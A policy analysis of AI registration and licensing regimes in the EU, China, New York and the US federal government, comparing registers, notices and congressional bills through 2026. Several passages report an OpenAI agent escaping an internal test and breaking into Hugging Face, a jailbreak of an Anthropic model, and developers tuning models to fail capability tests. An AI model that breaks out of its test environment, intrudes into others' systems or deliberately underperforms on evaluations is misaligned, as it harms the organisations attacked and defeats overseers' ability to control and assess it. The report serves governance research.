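A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it works in one of the listed fields, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task, but the company must still register it. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored it in their 2026 deal but with a shorter form, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

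The restored duty matters more than the small amount of information on the form suggests, because it at least lets officials search for companies that claimed an exemption and check some of them. Without it, officials would lose sight of a company that wrongly exempted itself, much as the New England Compounding Center stayed out of drug registration by describing itself as a pharmacy.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also delayed the main rules for the listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, the rules will now apply from August 2, 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

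The postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in the fifth. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty formally remained applicable on August 2, 2026. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the first section, so companies had a duty to register these systems before the rules for identifying them applied. Regulators are unlikely to learn much from the database before December 2027.

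The EU database will have gaps even after the rules start to apply. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities face stricter treatment. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database until its maker significantly changed the design. By contrast, when Congress created drug listing in 1972, it required registered firms to list the drugs they were already making.

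### Notices about the most powerful models

The EU's other filing duty covers models that the Commission presumes to pose systemic risk because of the computing used to train them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

Developers have to book computers well in advance, so the Commission's AI Office expects them to estimate the total computing for a large training run before it starts and to notify the office if the estimate is above the threshold, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. If Tern were planning a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, it would be expected to notify the office before training began. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would require an entry only before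 public release, which could be many months later.

If Tern argues in its notice that its model is an exception and the Commission disagrees, the extra duties continue to apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as risky can ask for reconsideration after six months but must give new reasons. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, so the procedure is a notification rather than a license.

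*Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could check the list for missing models, but they might not know about models that a developer never releases.

The 2026 amendment did not delay the notices. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, including inspections and penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues. Developers have had duties under the general-purpose model rules since August 2025, but four months of enforcement is too short a time to tell whether they notify on time or what officials do with the notices.

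### New York's disclosure statement

Among American AI rules, New York's is the closest to FDA establishment registration. From January 1, 2027, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law will prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. California's otherwise similar law does not require such a filing, according to Morrison Foerster.

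The statement goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out its contents:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and each office in New York
- its major owners
- three people whom officials can contact

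If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds an ownership stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. If the owner or parent is publicly traded, the statement need only list holders of at least 50 percent. Few public companies have such a shareholder, so this part of the statement will often be blank.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner. Requiring renewal after a change of owner should keep developers from dropping off the list after a sale, as some food facilities did. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. It will divide its running costs among them, and because so few companies qualify, each could face a substantial bill.

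The law requires registration rather than a license, because it bans developers from operating without a statement but gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete filing. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid costs. The fine is small for a large developer, since a full year of it comes to $365,000, which Tern earns in about ten minutes. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to send the state a required document, and a court might decide that the statement is such a document.

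The fine also has a drafting problem. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." The office can probably define the missing term by rule.

The statement's bigger weakness is that it names no models. Developers also do not have to state where they train their models, where they store the weights or who operates the computers, so an official investigating the DoseDesk case would find Tern's telephone number but not the March snapshot. Some of the missing information will be on developers' own websites. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report gives the release date, intended uses, languages and restrictions, and a large developer must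 add summaries of its risk assessments. These reports amount to a product listing spread across company websites, with no common numbering.

Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. China's service filing has no comparable requirement.

The office could improve the register without a new law. It can decide what the statement must contain and adopt further reporting rules, so it could ask for model versions and the location of weights. The rule hasn't taken effect, and it isn't yet clear whether the office will do this. The first test will be whether the published list includes every company that should be on it.

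### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government briefly planned to collect more information than New York will. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The reports would have covered training plans, the security of the work, who held the model weights and the results of red-team tests.

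The rule would not have let the government stop a training run. Its main advantage was the duty to report clusters, which would have covered developers that own their data centers. Officials could then have looked for large clusters whose owners reported no training.

The proposal depended on the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bureau never finished the rule, so the rule produced no reports and no evidence of how well it would have worked. Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States was left with no registration rules specifically for AI, only ordinary company registration and the rules for products that happen to contain AI, such as medical devices.

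### The rules compared

| | China, AI services | EU, high-risk database | EU, systemic-risk notice | New York | US federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Companies offering the public AI services that could influence opinion | Providers of AI for listed uses such as hiring | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Large frontier developers | Developers above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters |
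| What | Model's origin, training data, safeguards and a security assessment | The company, the system and its purpose | The model and evidence that it meets the threshold | Names, offices, owners and contacts | Training plans, security, control of weights and test results |
| When | Before release | Before sale | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | Before operating, then every two years | Every quarter |
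| What is public | Filed services and their numbers | Most entries | A list of models | A list of developers | Nothing |
| Those who do not file | Officials can take the service down | Fines | Fines | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | The rule never took effect |
| Can officials refuse? | In practice, yes | No | No | No | No |

China is also the only one of the three that relies much on other companies to find services that have not filed. App stores check for compliance, and apps must display their model's filing number, so customers can notice if it is missing. The EU and New York rely mainly on developers to come forward. Hadfield would go further than China and penalize commercial buyers who use a model without checking its registration.

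Pell falls below the European and New York thresholds, but it would have to file in China if it offered a chatbot to the public there. Tern would have to file under all of these rules. If Tern kept its best model for its own staff, it would not have to file that model as a service in China. New York's office would receive a summary of any assessment of that model's risks, but the summary might not identify which version was assessed.

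## Licensing of frontier models in the United States in 2026

The federal government still has no register of AI developers, but since June 2026 it has influenced when leading American companies release their models. An order President Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary review and ruled out licensing. Within six weeks, officials had forced two Anthropic models off the market and delayed one from OpenAI. Members of Congress have since drawn up proposals for licensing laws, but they disagree about whether the company, the model or the tester should need the license.

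### A voluntary order, then two interventions

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave about 50 organizations access instead of releasing it to the public. On May 4, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would have to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug."

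The government already tested some models by agreement. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted testing in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. Officials disagreed about how much further to go, because some feared that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks and others feared that reviews would stifle innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made review compulsory. A draft that Trump rejected in May gave the government 90 days with each model.

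The final order made review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days. Under the procedure described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Security Agency and other agencies write a classified benchmark for hacking ability. A developer that opts in submits its model. If the model scores high enough, the government gets access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partner," an outside organization that receives the model early. Officials also help choose these partners, although the order contains no criteria for doing so. Section 3 provides that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

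On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred non-US citizens from using the models, and the public lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whom it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to widen access quickly. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

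### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. It says the president now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, although Congress has given him no explicit power to do this. The center regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

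The controls on Anthropic had legal force, but no law prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI waited anyway, though Altman's comment suggests it would have preferred not to. The center's explanation, that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, is plausible. OpenAI was also unusually willing to accept review. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing before release. The Decoder points out that such a rule would favor large, well-funded companies.

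The practice seems to have lasted beyond the two interventions in one month, which alone would be weak evidence of a system. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

A drug company has protections that OpenAI lacked. It can read in the statute what it must prove about its drug, knows when a decision is due, and can ask for a hearing if the FDA opposes approval. Officials held back GPT-5.6 before they had finished the framework for reviewing models. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, and several senators have written to ask what it contains.

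Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but reject the Democratic National Committee. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had sued after the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk.

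The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to define that power and make it subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### Self-policing since September

In September the administration moved toward lighter rules. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of other leading developers agreed. Two days later, Trump asked on social media when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax." AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst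 harms* (2026) reports that Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which is now the White House's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors and have their boards review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing," and MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he described the agreement as "morally binding."

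After a December 3 meeting with the companies that signed the AI accord, the White House said they would hire external auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31.

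None of this gives the government the power to refuse. The administration can still ask a developer to wait, as it asked OpenAI. American developers therefore now face a published accord with no legal force and an unpublished framework that may be backed by the threat of export controls.

### Five proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the five main proposals. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version keeps the private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the lead Republican, has not formally joined the revised version.

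Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, then a discussion draft. Maloy is the act's only Republican backer. The American AI Security Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, dates from November 10. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework without bill text.

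| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | American AI Security Act | National AI Charter Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could refuse or stop | Verifiers' licenses; models in an emergency | Model releases | Models that fail government standards | Model releases, for a limited time | Company charters and high-risk systems |
| When review happens | At least every six months | Before release | Before internal use or release | Before release and after substantial changes | Before operating, every ten years, and before releasing high-risk systems |
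| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | NSA | Government facilities and certified nonprofits |
| What the developer must satisfy | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The regulator | Government safety standards | NSA recommendations | Government safety tests |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to register and private verifiers to get a license, and would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. Developers would not need permission to train or release models.

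The proposed federal register would require almost the same details as New York's and would also not list a developer's models. Developers would renew every year instead of every two, and the fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as the first federal registry of frontier developers.

### Why the trigger matters

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was running an unreleased model in an internal test. If the MONITOR Act had been in force, OpenAI would not yet have needed approval, because that requirement begins at release. The American AI Security Act would also have applied too late, as would the administration's voluntary review, which takes place before a developer shares a model with trusted partners.

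The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a company releases a model or uses it internally. It comes closest to covering the Hugging Face case, although the final text would have to specify whether a company's own tests count as internal use. If they don't, a developer could run a dangerous experiment before anyone from the government had seen the model. Evaluators already working inside the company would be more likely to hear about the experiment in advance.

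The FRONTIER Act would instead have verifiers examine how the largest developers manage risk, including risk from internal use. Before an agent escaped, they could ask whether its test environment was properly sealed, but nobody would have to approve the test itself. Afterward, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, because the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

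Commerce might not have been able to act on that report. The bill allows an emergency order only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and its threshold for catastrophic risk is about as high as those in the California and New York laws. A break-in at one software company would probably not qualify unless officials expected worse to follow. The bill would give the government much better information about small incidents but little power to respond to them.

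Outside groups have pressed for earlier review of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organizations in a September letter asking the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Amodei went further on November 30, proposing that developers assess risks before training an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

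Review before training would cover every later danger, including theft of the weights, but officials would have no finished model to test and could examine only the training plan, the security arrangements and the developer's previous models. The FDA also clears drugs for human trials early, but by then the company has a finished molecule and results from animals. Review before internal use is a better match for the FDA's rule because the developer would have a model to test, and the model would not yet have had access to the company's systems.

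Some risks grow during development instead of appearing at one checkpoint. Amodei also suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make developers set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

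### Embedded evaluators and licensed verifiers

Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside AI companies and test their models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would leave testing to independent verification organizations. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

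Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a verifier's license would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering its testing methods, staff qualifications and procedure for correcting faults. An Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the license only if the plan was good enough.

Suppose Tern, the fictional developer, hires a verifier. The verifier can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine Tern's systems. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to Tern and Commerce at the same time. Tern has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether they are adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

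These rules would remove some of the limits on METR's reviews of Anthropic. Unlike Anthropic, Tern could not veto or edit the report that Commerce received. The public would still get a redacted copy, but Commerce could check whether the redactions were justified. The verifier would also have to disclose any significant limits on its access.

Tern would still choose its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill partly offsets this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified fail the safety standard, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license. The bill also doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same verifier. If AI assessors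 become less reliable with repeat visits, as device inspectors seem to, Commerce should add a rotation rule.

There may be too few verifiers at first. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no private market for verification exists yet, so the government should do the testing itself at first and hand it over gradually. Gottheimer likewise said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk. The American AI Security Act would give the testing to the NSA. The NSA's reviews would focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so they might miss a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

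Government evaluators would have the clearances, but an agency would have to recruit and keep these staff. The FDA has struggled to do the same for drug inspectors, whose skills are less scarce. An agency would also need to rotate evaluators based inside one company.

### Standards and missed deadlines

The verifiers in the July FRONTIER text would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose Tern's next model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would reject that risk, particularly if the damage included deaths and most of the benefits went to Tern and its customers. The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody yet knows how to measure.

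The SAFE AI Act would leave the standards to the government, which avoids Tern's arithmetic, but officials would still need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Any agency that had to set pass marks would face the same problem.

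Officials may also fail to finish a review on time. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law allowed three times as long for review and had a similar default, which Congress ended in 1962.

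An understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. But if developers had to wait indefinitely, the same shortage could block harmless updates. Tern retrained its chatbot in March and again in May, so a 60-day review of the March version might end just as its replacement was ready. The choice between these risks would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because approval is central to it.

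Delay would affect the FRONTIER Act at an earlier stage, the licensing of verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client, so the duty would never begin if Commerce licensed none. The emergency power does not depend on verifiers, so the Secretary could still stop a model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three they compare, but consider the 18-month delay its biggest problem.

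Under Jayapal's framework, companies whose charters Congress approves would have to seek approval again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. If a charter expired while Congress was deadlocked, the company might lose its right to operate unless the bill included a grace period.

### How a developer could challenge a refusal

Federal law generally lets a company ask a court to review an agency's final decision, so a developer would have some recourse even under a bill with no appeal procedure. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law, so Anthropic had weaker protection in June than it probably would have had under a licensing statute. This helps explain why the Center for American Progress wants judicial review regardless of which legal power a president uses.

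To issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it and, if the government had published relevant testing methods, a technical assessment that applied them. To act quickly, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026)). Each order would have to state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The bill would also allow an order to be set aside, limited or suspended.

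An order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer, so Tern would have to switch the model off before contesting it. That is reasonable if the danger is imminent. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model. It would bind Tern, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. An order might not bind someone who had independently downloaded an open-weight model from Oriel.

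The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process along with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jayapal's framework raises a harder problem for large companies. A company that failed to win a charter could do little except lobby for one, because courts don't order Congress to pass laws.

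### What happens to the bills in January

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. The June draft of that package would have overridden, for at least three years, state laws on how developers build models. None of the three newer texts that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

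Companies are also trying to shape future legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Amodei endorsed independent testing, with the government able to block unsafe models.

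Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go beyond licensing. He plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and suspend advanced AI development until the department sets safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity.

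Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need Republican votes, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump could veto whatever passed. An interagency task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

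## Would registration make oversight possible?

The bills in Congress combine registration with audits, emergency orders or approval before release. Some researchers would start with registration alone, because officials do not yet know enough about AI to write good standards.

### The case for registering without licensing

When Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry in 2023, they pointed out that officials knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. The companies could only guess what their competitors had. A register would let one government office see the whole field without requiring developers to meet a standard or wait for permission.

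McKernon and colleagues advise against attaching licenses or compulsory standards to the first registers. They argue that those tools work in mature industries, where regulators understand which precautions reduce which risks. AI safety testing is much less developed, so officials could be enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood.

Hadfield took the argument further in a 2026 paper on legal infrastructure, the institutions and procedures a government needs before it can make or enforce rules. She borrows the idea of "legibility" from the scholar James Scott. Early states couldn't tax people they couldn't identify, so they mapped land and required surnames, which China's Qin dynasty began doing in the 4th century BCE. Frontier AI is hard for a modern state to see because companies build it in secret and people can use it for almost anything. Officials can buy a car and take it apart,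 but they can't do that with a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

The case for registration depends on four claims:

- Officials can identify the developers and models that belong on the register.
- They would learn things from it that they don't already know.
- They would act on what they learned.
- The benefits would exceed the costs and risks.

### Who belongs on the register

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed critique. It is closer to a list of conditions for a useful register than a rejection of the idea. One of its eleven authors, Cuéllar, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal.

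Guha and colleagues argue that the criteria for registration may not track risk. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, and size is a poor substitute because small models keep improving. Hadfield answers that the threshold was not meant to measure danger. The 2023 proposal set it just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge about models past that point.

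A single threshold can't track both the frontier and the danger. Officials must raise it to follow the frontier as developers train larger models, but they may have to lower it to cover dangerous small models as these improve. A register built on Hadfield's reasoning would cover the leading companies and miss a start-up like Pell.

Test scores would be a more direct measure of ability, but they are easy to distort. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data. A developer that wants to stay off the register could also adjust a model to fail the test.

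The US government has struggled to list its own AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used it. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI, and added it to the public inventory only after academics pointed out the omission. About thirty Stanford students had spent more than a year compiling an earlier inventory.

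Those failures came mostly from asking hundreds of offices to decide what counts as AI. A frontier register would mostly avoid this problem because it would cover a few companies that know they are AI developers. The European Union's database of high-risk systems is more vulnerable to it, because a bank or an employer has to decide whether its software is AI.

A low threshold would also bring back the problem of volume. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face. If 1 percent of them had to register, officials would have 1,200 entries to check, about the number of services China has processed in three years.

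### What officials would learn

Officials can already identify the leading AI developers without a registry. When New York opened its registration portal this autumn, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) already named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that would have to use it. Five leading developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, and most also publish their safety policies. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry frameworks for frontier AI and found that all of them call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

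For these companies, a register of names and addresses would add very little. A register of models would add more, because a safety framework describes general policy and doesn't show that Tern retrained its chatbot in March, or which version a hospital is using. Developers can also redact the published copy of the framework.

The register would be most useful for companies that officials aren't watching. A newcomer would have to file when it crossed the threshold, and a laboratory with a new owner would have to update its entry. Without a duty to file, a company could publish nothing without breaking a rule. Hadfield and colleagues expect registration to separate companies that follow simple rules from those that merit a closer look by law enforcement. But a company that evaded the rule would not appear in the register, so officials would need outside records, such as cloud companies' rental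 lists, to find it.

A register would have done little to help officials trace the Hugging Face break-in. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on July 21. A register that listed models only from their public release, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would have missed the unreleased model that OpenAI's agent used. Even a register that included it would have given officials only a short list of companies to call, most of which they could have guessed.

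Hadfield's 2026 paper also proposes registering AI agents. Companies already have to give the state an address where anyone suing them can send legal papers, and an agent that signs contracts or orders goods would similarly need a public identity. If the law made the user or the developer liable, that identity would have to be traceable to them. This rule would suit ordinary commerce, because businesses could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because an agent can break into a computer system without identifying itself.

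Sometimes the government has information but the officials who need it don't. In June, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model after another company discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the company that found it alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. If a register had recorded who had tested Fable and when, those officials could have asked the testers whether the flaw was unusual before cutting off access worldwide, although the register would not have contained the jailbreak itself.

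### Whether anyone would act

Clinical trials show that registration can fail to secure compliance when officials don't enforce the rules. Federal law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a public database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules. The sponsors were easy to find because they had registered their trials, but officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided imposing penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day.

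Hedge funds are a more encouraging case. Guha and colleagues report evidence that funds misreported less after they had to register, apparently because registration led them to change their internal governance. Hadfield hopes for a similar effect in AI, since a developer must keep good records of its models to describe them to the government. Some of the benefit could therefore come without much official action. But Guha and colleagues warn that finding false or missing statements takes auditors or whistleblowers, and a company that expects neither has less reason to be careful.

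American officials would start with few staff. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way considers too small to test models systematically. New York is better prepared to review companies' safety frameworks, because it will have help from a new research center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. But a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would pursue a company that failed to register.

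Hadfield proposes penalizing buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, which would partly make up for the shortage of officials. Employers already have a similar duty to check that new workers are allowed to work in the country. Foreign developers would then need to register to sell to American companies. McKernon and colleagues would give buyers 6 to 12 months to learn the rule and would focus enforcement on businesses, since prosecuting individual chatbot users would waste public money.

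The same duty would let the government stop businesses from using a model. Suppose Tern reports that its new model can break into power-grid software without human help. Officials look through the register and find two similar models whose developers have never tested for this ability. They ask for test results, and if a developer refuses, they suspend its registration and its business customers must stop using the model. Software might have to check the register every time it sent the model a question. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should also have to check.

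The power to suspend a developer's registration is the best answer to Guha and colleagues' point that registration is most clearly useful when it feeds into a government decision. It would also bring registration much closer to licensing, as it did for food facilities. To avoid repeating the problems of June's export controls, a law creating this power would need to state the grounds for suspension and give developers a way to appeal.

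### Researchers, spies and growing scope

One of the main risks McKernon and colleagues identify is that registration requirements could be so heavy that companies slow down or avoid filing. Guha and colleagues worry that a burdensome register could leave society knowing less about large models, because much of what the public knows about them comes from academics and open-source developers. A high threshold would exempt nearly all of these researchers and developers for now, but it would protect researchers less if officials later lowered it to cover small dangerous models.

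They also question whether AI is the right thing to register for some dangers. When they searched Wikipedia for how to create a pandemic, they found pointers much like those chatbots gave in a well-known 2023 test. They suggest that controls on laboratory materials might do more. Today's models are much more capable than the ones tested, but controls on materials would still be worth having because they work wherever a criminal gets the instructions.

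A detailed register would also attract spies. Besides test results, it could hold the names of people with access to the weights, which would help thieves choose whom to bribe or threaten. McKernon and colleagues also fear that if figures on training compute showed developers how close their rivals are, they might cut corners on safety. To protect the register, they suggest that governments draw on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. The weights themselves would stay with developers, so stealing the register would not give a thief a model.

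The FRONTIER Act's register would hold little information, but the Act would also create files more sensitive than the register. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer that redacted a public safety report would have to send Commerce the full version. Only officials with a specific need could see the reports on incidents and internal use. The literal wording of that limit doesn't cover the unredacted safety reports, though Commerce could protect them by regulation. State attorneys general could also request the incident and internal-use reports, which might put copies in up to fifty more offices.

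A safer design would leave the most sensitive documents with the developer. The register would list each test, the version it covered and when the developer ran it. An official who needed the results would read them at the company. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require their outside auditors to read documents this way.

Critics also expect any register to grow. McKernon and colleagues say theirs is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, compulsory off-switches, restricted access and audits among its possible later uses. Hadfield calls the registry a "seed crystal" for future regulatory agencies. These proponents therefore plan for growth, though they would make it depend on evidence of need.

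The FDA's registers grew, but Congress had to pass a law each time, so the companies affected had a chance to object. New York's office can ask for more information by rule, which is quicker and gives companies less protection against an expanding register.

The strongest argument for accepting some growth is that other rules need a register to work. Guha and colleagues agree that officials can't make sense of incident reports unless they can tell when two reports concern the same system. They also suggest copying another feature of clinical trials by having developers register their safety tests before running them. A company that announced ten tests and published eight would have to explain the other two.

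### What each side could accept

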